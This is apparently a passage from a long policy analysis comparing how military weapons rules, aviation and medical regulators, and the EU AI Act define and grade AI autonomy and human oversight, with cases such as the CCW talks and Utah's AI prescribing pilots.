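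The CSIS proposal addresses a gap in the directive. If software recommends 200 targets in an hour and an officer approves every one, the officer has an average of 18 seconds for each. Missiles fired at these targets count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets, although the software did most of the selecting. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so its rules cover the software only if the software counts as part of the weapon.

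### Scoring the mission and the surroundings

The directive's classes don't measure how difficult a machine's job is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to measure this with the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, which it began developing with government agencies and contractors in 2003.

ALFUS scores an unmanned system on three axes. Human independence depends on how often people have to intervene, for how long and with how much effort. Mission complexity covers the number and variety of tasks, the decisions they require and the coordination between them. Environmental complexity includes terrain, weather, moving obstacles and enemy interference. Evaluators break a mission into smaller tasks, score those, and combine the scores for the whole mission. A summary scale runs from 0, for remote control, to 10, for a system that needs almost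 no human help with the hardest missions in the most extreme environments.

This answers part of Johnson and colleagues' objection that autonomy depends on the task and the situation. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone no longer gets the same grade as one that crosses a battlefield alone. But the summary number can be confusing. Suppose that evaluators give the three axes equal weight and score two robots out of 10:

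| Robot | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols an empty car park all day without help | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Searches a collapsed building, with frequent help | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The robot that needs more help gets the higher level of "autonomy". NIST calls what the framework measures "contextual autonomous capability", which is more accurate because two of the three axes describe the difficulty of what the robot can do. The average also depends on how the axes are weighted, and there is no obvious way to weigh operator interventions against difficult conditions such as a sandstorm. Keeping the three scores separate avoids both problems, but then there is no single level to put in a contract or a rule.

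ALFUS also doesn't measure decision authority. A drone that flies a long mission alone and requires human approval only before firing could score highly on human independence, since it needs so little attention. A drone that fires without approval might score only slightly higher, even though the directive is about this difference.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, whose verdict of "unproductive" Shneiderman quotes, argued in a July 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, that levels were a poor way to design autonomous machines. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the same report also urged the department to use autonomy "more aggressively" in military missions.

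The argument's premise is that military capability comes from people and computers working together. A drone, for example, relies on its software, a sensor operator and an intelligence analyst to find a target. Levels of autonomy draw attention to the computer's share of the work, so engineers may improve that share while making the whole team worse. A drone that needs no pilot but sends three times as much video may only move work from the pilot to the analyst.

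The Board also objected that levels imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades and that designers can build a vehicle to stay at one grade for a whole mission. In practice, a drone may land by itself, follow a route under supervision and leave target identification entirely to people. It may do several of these things at once, so a single level would be wrong for most of the mission.

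The Board's last premise was that no military machine is autonomous in the sense of being independent of people. Humans supervise every system at some level and set limits in its software. Treating autonomy as a component inside the vehicle obscures those choices, and the Board thought this encouraged fears of uncontrolled machines. It concluded that the department should stop spending time and money on reconciling definitions and stop basing its plans on levels of autonomy.

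In their place it proposed a framework with three views of a system. The first shows which thinking tasks go to the computer and which go to each person in the chain of command, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second shows how that division changes between phases, such as take-off, search and attack. The third shows trade-offs. For example, a route planner that is very efficient in expected conditions may fail badly when something surprising happens, so a designer should choose deliberately between efficiency and resilience.

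The point about phases is the strongest. It is a serious problem for both the 1978 scale and an ALFUS average when someone applies a single number to a whole mission. It is less of a problem for the four-function model from 2000, though that model would need new grades for each phase. The premise about human supervision is less reassuring, because a person who set a drone's limits months ago is barely supervising it when it attacks someone.

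The Board was also writing for people who design and buy systems. An official who accepts everything it wrote about design still needs a rule for which weapons to send to the Under Secretary for approval, and the Board's three views don't supply one. The directive, first issued four months later, provides that rule without grading machine intelligence.

### Geneva: what counts as an autonomous weapon

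Defining autonomous weapons is harder when more than a hundred governments have to agree. Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported that international forums still had no agreed definition.

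Definitions of autonomous weapons differ partly because weapons have had some autonomy for a long time. France has described an autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, especially by attacking targets outside the limits set for it. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, does not meet this definition. Some academics call a weapon autonomous if it can release lethal force without a human operating it, making the decision or confirming it. Their definition covers a Phalanx in automatic mode and arguably a landmine, which the US directive excludes by name.

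If a treaty restricts autonomous weapons, the definition determines which countries must change weapons they already own or are developing. A country can therefore undermine a ban while claiming to support it, by insisting on a definition that excludes its own weapons. Because the convention works by consensus, any one country can block the wording.

In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let countries work on possible rules without first deciding whether the result would be a binding treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" divided into boxes on different subjects. During the September 2025 session, he rewrote the first box and returned it to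 the delegates within days (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

The group finished its work in early September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) says the group adopted its report on September 4, while *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, puts the agreement on September 5. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target with force" even if its human operator does not intervene.

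The UN description is close to the American definition. It adds the verb "identify", but this may change little because the US directive defines selection as identifying a target. It is less clear whether the UN description covers supervised weapons. The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, but the UN description doesn't mention them. Its use of the word "can" suggests that it covers an automatic ship's gun even while the crew watches, since the gun is able to fire without them. A government that wanted to exclude the gun could argue that a crew ready to stop it is already intervening.

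The report calls this a characterization. An article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, asks in its subtitle whether the result is "Consensus Without Agreement". The text is not binding, so governments could accept it without giving up their own definitions.

### What happened in November

Campaigners hoped the text would lead directly to treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November.

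Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations but did not succeed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for opposing stronger language. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

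The argument for leaving the definition open is that it let countries discuss prohibitions, human control and legal reviews when they could never have agreed on a definition at the start. Support grew during those discussions. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research, part of the campaign against these weapons, counted more than 70. A flexible description can also outlast particular technologies. Civilian lawmakers have made similar choices. The EU's AI Act, for example, leaves the degree of autonomy open.

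The argument against a vague definition is that it lets governments postpone the real disagreement. Each can endorse controls on "autonomous weapons" while assuming that the term covers only other countries' weapons. Meanwhile, the weapons are changing, and a treaty would be harder to negotiate once several armies relied on drones that operate without human oversight. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that such drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has proved this.

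The events of 2026 slightly favor the first view. The experts agreed on a description by September, which they might not have done if they had needed one before discussing anything else. But they still got no mandate to negotiate in November, so the lack of a definition can't have been the only obstacle. Russia's opposition and the consensus rule would have been enough to block one however well the experts had defined the weapons. A more precise text might even have lost the support of some countries that accepted this one.

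### Meaningful human control

The definition of autonomous weapons is disputed partly because people expect it to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 promoted from 2013, acceptability depends instead on whether the people using a weapon know enough about it and its surroundings, have the time and ability to exercise judgement, and can limit what it attacks, where and for how long.

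Judging weapons by meaningful control gives different results from the American classes. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour is in the loop but has little meaningful control, because 18 seconds per target is too short to check whether a building is a barracks or a school. A ship's captain may have more control over an automatic gun if the ship is far from civilian traffic, the gun fires only at fast incoming missiles, and the captain switches it on for ten minutes. The gun selects its own targets, but the captain has a good idea of what they will be.

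The phrase "meaningful human control" is weak because "meaningful" has no agreed threshold. Governments have also chosen different words, which allow different amounts of human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares several of them. British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", NATO to appropriate "judgment and care", and the United States to human judgement. Control suggests that someone can still affect the weapon after launch. Judgement is the easiest of these to satisfy, because a commander can exercise it before launch and have no way of intervening afterwards.

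Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported arguments over a draft that combined the terms as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The report of September 2026 states that complying with the laws of war requires both control and human judgement, but it allows people to exercise control indirectly, through measures taken before or during the weapon's use. A government could therefore argue that choosing the search area and the type of target before launch is enough, even for a drone that nobody can contact afterwards.

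The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted firmer limits. Its working paper for the final session recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. An inspector could check a rule about targets more easily than one requiring meaningful control. The ban would also rule out a drone that attacks any soldier it finds, however carefully its operator chose the area.

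## Aviation and medicine: levels based on who may overrule the machine

AI levels in aviation and medicine mostly measure decision authority. Pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors usually have some chance to overrule their machines, and the levels depend on when they have that chance and what happens if they don't use it.

### Aviation's six grades

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets and enforces civil aviation safety rules. It defines its AI levels in a series of concept papers, which are guidance, not law. The second paper covered Levels 1 and 2, and EASA (2024) described Level 2 systems as those that "automatically take decisions under human oversight". A draft of the third adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until August 12.

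Each level has two grades. The last column of this table applies them to a hypothetical tool that keeps aircraft apart:

| Grade | What the system does | The user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers and analyses information | Full | Highlights two aircraft on converging paths |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests turning one of them |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Works out and sends a turn that the controller asked for |
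| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial | Handles routine traffic while the controller deals with a storm |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and alerts a user if necessary | Limited | Manages all the traffic, with a controller on call elsewhere |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts | None | Manages a drone route with nobody on duty |

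The grades up to 2A roughly follow the order of the four-function model, from gathering information to acting on it. Above 2A, the machine's functions stay the same and only the human's authority changes.

The tool might send an aircraft the same instruction at levels 2A and 2B. The controller can intervene in any action at both levels, but at 2B no longer checks each decision beforehand, as is possible at 2A. At 2B the controller and the tool also share a goal and can reassign tasks as the traffic changes, so the tool has to show the controller what it is doing and why.

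At level 3A, the controller can override only certain decisions, and only after an alert. This creates the same takeover problem as level 3 driving, because a newly alerted controller must first work out where the aircraft are.

### What developers have to show

In an EASA presentation from November 2025, some objectives apply from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2, so a developer who moves up a level keeps the old duties and gains new ones.

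One duty at every level is "learning assurance", which means the developer has to show that the training data represent the conditions of use and that the trained model works on data not used in training. Engineers can trace conventional aviation software back to written requirements, but they can't do this line by line for a neural network because its behaviour comes from its training data. EASA also expects developers to make outputs explainable and to assess ethical risks. The extra duties at Level 2 mostly concern how the human and the machine work together.

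EASA considers the level and the harm a failure could cause separately, so the level alone doesn't determine how strict the assurance must be. A tool that suggests a fuel-saving altitude and one that suggests how to avoid a collision could both be at level 1B, but the second needs much stronger evidence. This separation is an advantage over ALFUS, the framework for unmanned systems, whose summary score mixes independence with difficulty.

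EASA began turning the guidance into rules in November 2025. EASA says its first proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

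### The right to overrule and the ability to use it

Pilots who formally have full authority over a system can have less in practice. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. TCAS is conventional software, but in most aircraft it would resemble a 1B tool because the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a TCAS alert directed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while a controller told them to descend. The crew obeyed the controller. A cargo jet's crew also descended, following their own TCAS alert, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International procedures now state clearly that pilots should follow TCAS over a conflicting instruction from a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots still move the controls, but they have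 much less freedom to reject the advice than the label "assistance" implies.

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Pilots could switch off the motor it used, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, and the crews had little time to work out what was happening. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Failures like this are one reason pilots' representatives care about explainability. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association objects to "black box" systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track. The association adds that calling a system AI doesn't justify accepting less control over it. EASA recognises that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. Better explanations might help with both problems, but they take time to read, and a pilot seconds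 from a collision may be safer obeying the system.

### Medicine's billing categories

American doctors report their services to insurers with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) publishes. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software by its output and by what that output does in a patient's care. The panel that maintains the codes revised the scheme in May 2026.

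Suppose a patient with diabetes wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. Assistive software might mark the parts of the glucose record that deserve a doctor's attention, without scoring or interpreting them. Augmentative software might calculate a risk score for dangerously low blood sugar. An average glucose reading wouldn't count as augmentative, because the output has to be more than a descriptive statistic. Autonomous software interprets the data itself and concludes, for example, that the patient needs less insulin.

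The autonomous category has three levels, which differ in what happens if the doctor does nothing:

- At Level I, the software recommends a lower dose, and the dose stays the same unless the doctor accepts.
- At Level II, it warns the doctor that it is about to lower the dose and goes ahead unless the doctor cancels.
- At Level III, it lowers the dose and keeps adjusting it. The doctor reviews the results, usually over several adjustments, and can intervene.

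If the doctor ignores every message for a weekend, the patient's dose is unchanged at Level I and lower at the other two levels. Levels I and II match levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale.

Before its May revision, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* described a Level II system as initiating an option that "may require" a doctor's action to take effect. This left unclear whether the option would take effect if the doctor did nothing. The revision clarifies this by requiring a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel the action before it happens. It doesn't specify how long is reasonable, which could be minutes for insulin and days for a cholesterol drug.

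The categories supply wording for billing codes and do not give software permission to treat anyone. A code lets a doctor report a service but does not oblige an insurer to pay for it. A January post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) criticized the appendix for never explaining its purpose. The current text says the classification is for wording codes. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* also suggests that insurers could use the categories in payment policy and that doctors could use them to judge how much oversight software needs.

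The number of codes classified this way has grown from one in 2021 to 43, counting codes accepted for years up to 2028. These figures count kinds of service, not products or patients, so they don't show how much doctors use autonomous AI. Most AI services start with temporary codes, which let researchers collect data on how well the services work. The AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* gives examples from 2025, including augmentative analysis of electrocardiograms and chest images.

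### Surgical robots

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues counted surgical robots by level of autonomy. They searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. From 37,981 records, they identified 49 surgical robots and graded each by its ability to make decisions and take actions.

One scale for surgical robots runs from 1 to 5. A Level 1 robot assists while the surgeon stays in continuous control, for example by steadying an instrument. At Level 2 it performs a specific task that the surgeon starts, and at Level 3 it can propose plans, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. Level 4 robots would make medical decisions under supervision, and Level 5 robots would need no surgeon.

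About 86% of the robots were at Level 1, 8% at Level 2, 6% at Level 3, and none at a higher level. The count covers cleared models, so a robot used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one with few buyers. It excludes robots still in research laboratories.

The human's role at "Level 3" differs across the three scales. A surgeon approves a Level 3 robot's plan before the robot acts, a doctor has to step in to stop Level III software, and a Level 3 aviation system may have no human user present.

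### The Utah acne pilot

All these schemes give a system a fixed level, but a regulator can also widen a system's authority in stages as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients pay $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). They upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health, and the AI chooses from a short list of approved treatments.

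The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as permitted treatments, and rules out all oral drugs. "Hard stops" block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a human doctor at any time.

The published accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a timetable based on patient numbers, while the state's page describes a stricter first stage and a test for leaving it:

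| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State's page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions to 500 patients, and a physician reviews them daily | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample each week | Auditors check at least 10% each month, and physicians review every reported harm or disagreement |

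The state's page may describe its general model for such pilots rather than Nolla's exact schedule. The company must follow its own proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes part of the contract. The agreement also requires every party to sign any change.

In the AMA's terms, the first stage is Level I because nothing happens until a physician agrees. The second is closest to Level III, since the AI issues the prescription and a physician can only correct it later. The pilot skips Level II, in which a physician would get a warning and a chance to cancel. The third stage is also Level III, even though physicians no longer look at most prescriptions, so the AMA's levels do not distinguish it from the second.

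Delegating decisions to the AI does not transfer legal responsibility for them. Every prescription is issued under the licence of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record even if they have never seen the patient's photographs. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

### The evidence for each step

To leave the first stage under the state's model, a company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", and must then apply to advance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, the company had tested over 10,000 cases.

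A 95% standard allows a physician to disagree with one prescription in 20. That may be acceptable if the disagreements are about which of two mild creams to try first, but not if they are about treating a pregnant patient. The separate standard for hard stops is therefore more important for safety.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If the AI misses none in *n* such cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* for large *n*, at 95% confidence. With 300 cases, that is 1%. If only 10 of the company's 300 patients should trigger a hard stop, a perfect record is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. Testers can add simulated patients to increase the number of cases, and fixed rules are easier to test than a neural network's judgement, but neither helps if a patient answers a question about pregnancy incorrectly.

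Agreement is also only indirect evidence of good treatment. The physicians and the AI could make the same mistake, and a physician who sees the AI's answer first may simply accept it. The patients' weekly check-ins could provide better evidence, since they show whether the acne improved and whether the treatment caused problems.

The state's page gives no separate figure for moving from the second stage to the third, although this step removes the most human review. If the AI made three harmful errors in a month, a random 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time. Audits of this size are good at finding common faults, but finding rare ones depends mainly on patients noticing and reporting harm.

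An AI can also lose authority it has gained. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants how they would return to an earlier phase if results worsened. After a severe adverse event, a company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause autonomous prescribing and return to human review of every prescription. This is a sensible fallback, but it requires the company to keep enough physicians available to handle the volume the AI has reached.

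Utah has tightened the evidence it requires in an earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. Now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, so a good record with one group can't advance the others.

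### Supporters and critics

Supporters emphasise access to care. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, points to a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Acne is a reasonable condition for testing these claims, since the treatments are mild and patients can stop using a cream.

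In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always request one.

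That reply covers cases the AI recognises as difficult. The board also worries about patients who look routine and would seem different only to a doctor who examined them. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes data in which the reported incidents posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. This supports the state's position but can't rule out rarer, more serious errors. Utah kept the pilot but changed its process. The board now has an AI working group that comments on proposals, and KSL reports that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

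Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah's office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority. That describes the agreement correctly but doesn't answer Gerke's question.

Fadul told KSL that he would also like Nolla to offer the service from age 13, and that he sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. A year of good results with acne creams would be weak evidence for either expansion. The current pilot excludes teenagers, and a mistake with a urinary infection could do far more harm than the wrong acne cream, because an untreated infection can spread to the kidneys.

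## The EU AI Act: autonomy as a legal condition without a scale

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses the phrase "levels of autonomy" in its first definition but does not define the levels. EASA's aviation grades and the AMA's billing categories, by contrast, both specify who can overrule the machine. The Act covers a system only if it has some autonomy, but the duties of the companies that supply and use the system depend mostly on what it is for.

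The Act does have levels of risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Software that sorts CVs for employers, for example, is high-risk even if a recruiter checks its work. Most AI systems are in the lowest group, for which the Act sets no duties.

### A phrase from the OECD

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The system may, but need not, adapt after release. Recital 12, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

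The definition in the Commission's 2021 proposal relied on a list of programming techniques and did not mention autonomy, although one of the proposal's recitals said that AI systems can have varying levels of it. Lawmakers later moved that phrase into the definition. It comes from the OECD, whose 2019 definition of AI said that AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. In 2023 the OECD changed this to say that systems vary in their autonomy and in how they adapt after deployment. The Act keeps the 2019 phrase about autonomy but otherwise uses most of the 2023 wording.

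In both versions of the OECD definition, the sentence about autonomy reads as a remark that AI systems differ. Article 3(1) of the AI Act puts nearly the same words into a list of conditions, so a court may have to decide whether a particular system meets them. The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people delegate a task to it. The memorandum sets no minimum degree and didn't need to, because the OECD's definition imposes no duties.

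In July 2026 the EU amended much of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the definition unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in a marked-up copy of the text.

### Almost everything qualifies

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), autonomy is a necessary condition for being an AI system. The guidelines describe a range from systems whose every function a person operates by hand to systems that run without any human involvement. A system meets the condition if it has "some reasonable degree of independence of actions", which excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control.

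This is a low bar. A system meets it even if a person has to enter every input, as long as nobody controls the output by hand or specifies exactly what it will be. So a chatbot that answers one question and stops meets it, and so does an agent that works unattended on a company's computers for a week. Recital 12 doesn't use the word "reasonable" when it describes autonomy, and the Commission doesn't explain what the word adds.

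It is hard to think of software that would fail only the autonomy condition. The Commission says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's ability to infer its outputs is key to its autonomy. If so, a system that meets the inference condition will nearly always meet the autonomy condition too.

In practice, whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on whether it infers. The guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them by preset rules, although it chooses every move without help. They also exclude a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures. Both programs could run unattended. A spam filter that has learned from labelled emails counts as AI, even though it may need at least as much human involvement as the chess program.

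The guidelines come closest to a scale when they discuss outputs. According to the European Commission, predictions, content, recommendations and decisions involve humans to different degrees. For example, a recommendation to hire somebody becomes a decision if the system applies it automatically. But the four outputs don't form a consistent order, because the Commission says that predictions require the least human involvement and then describes a decision as the result of a process with no human intervention. The Act also doesn't set separate duties for each kind of output.

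The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the definition.

### The scale in ISO/IEC 22989

A graded scale was available when the EU was negotiating the Act. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology published in 2022, has seven levels:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | An operator controls everything |
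| 1 | Assistance | The system helps an operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some functions run by themselves, but someone outside the system stays in control |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system keeps doing a specific job, and someone is ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | Full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention |
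| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or field of use with no outside control or oversight |

The names of levels 0 to 5 closely follow SAE's driving levels. The standard reserves the word "autonomy" for level 6, while the Act uses it much more broadly, and the Commission considers even a spam filter to have some autonomy. Under the standard, an agent that completes a month of work unsupervised is still only automated, as long as it doesn't change its own goals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines a "fully autonomous" agent as level 5 and dismisses level 6 as science fiction.

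The Commission's guidelines cite the standard only for its definition of inference. According to Nannini and colleagues, lawmakers chose a definition that doesn't depend on any particular technology so that they wouldn't have to keep revising it as AI designs changed.

Adopting the table would still have left much room for dispute over a system's level. Suppose an agent writes and tests code by itself but needs an engineer's approval to release it. It could be at level 2, because some functions are automatic and the engineer stays in control, or at level 4, because it does parts of its mission without intervention. If legal duties began at level 3, a company would have a strong reason to argue that its agent was at level 2.

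### High-risk systems: approval is not enough

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an independent assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed both dates. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

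In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to classify systems. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the consultation would run until July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but no final version had appeared by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, although national authorities are likely to rely on it.

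The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III, since it can't change what the system is for. The company that supplies the system (the provider) can't avoid the high-risk rules just by requiring a person to approve the results.

Human involvement can matter indirectly, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

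The draft interprets these conditions narrowly. A tool that finds the relevant law for an official deciding on welfare benefits could be exempt because it supplies only general information, but a tool that recommends whether to grant a particular person's claim could not. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" probably goes beyond a narrow procedural task, because the label could affect what the official reads. Johnson and colleagues similarly criticised the 1978 scale, asking who holds the power if the machine can filter the options.

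Recruitment, one of the listed uses, shows how little the human's formal authority matters:

| What the software does | What the recruiter does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications into folders by job | Reads and judges every application | Probably not |
| Ranks the applicants | Chooses whom to interview | Yes |
| Ranks the applicants and prepares rejections | Approves each rejection | Yes |
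| Ranks the applicants and sends rejections | Nothing | Yes |

The last three versions range from about level 3 to level 7 or higher on the 1978 scale, but all are in the same legal class.

The American weapons directive can count a weapon as semi-autonomous even when an officer approves 200 software-generated targets in an hour. The draft EU guidelines avoid this problem because they cover the software's influence on the decision as well as who formally makes it. The two rules never apply to the same weapon, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

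The European Commission would assess an agent's connected parts as a single system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so dividing the work among them doesn't prevent a high-risk classification. In a hiring agent, for example, one part might collect CVs, another extract the facts and a third score them. The first two would be assessed together with the third, even though they might look procedural on their own. The four-function model, by contrast, grades each stage separately.

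General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single use. The European Commission proposes to look at everything the provider says about the product, including its advertising. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, it would count as high-risk. A line in the terms of service excluding those uses would not be enough if examples on the company's website show the agent screening job applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a "very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, which could reach ordinary chatbots and agents.

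SAE's driving levels also depend on what the manufacturer intends, and companies can exploit this by describing a car as level 2. The Commission's approach is harder to exploit because the Commission checks the stated intention against the company's marketing and the product's foreseeable uses. But the approach could also be too broad. The seller of a general office assistant might face the high-risk rules because of vague advertising, even if few customers use the product to make decisions about people.

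### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

Once a system is high-risk, its level of autonomy affects the human oversight the Act requires. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

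Article 14 requires that the people responsible for oversight be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. These requirements go beyond a formal right to intervene, which even an inattentive driver has.

Article 14 doesn't specify how much more oversight a more autonomous system needs. It sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement has an exception for police, border and asylum work where the law treats it as disproportionate.

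Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has tried to fill the gap with a non-binding guide that describes three levels. "Human in command", which applies to every system, means a person always keeps ultimate responsibility. "Human in the loop" has its usual meaning. "Human on the loop" is looser than usual, because the person only reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them.

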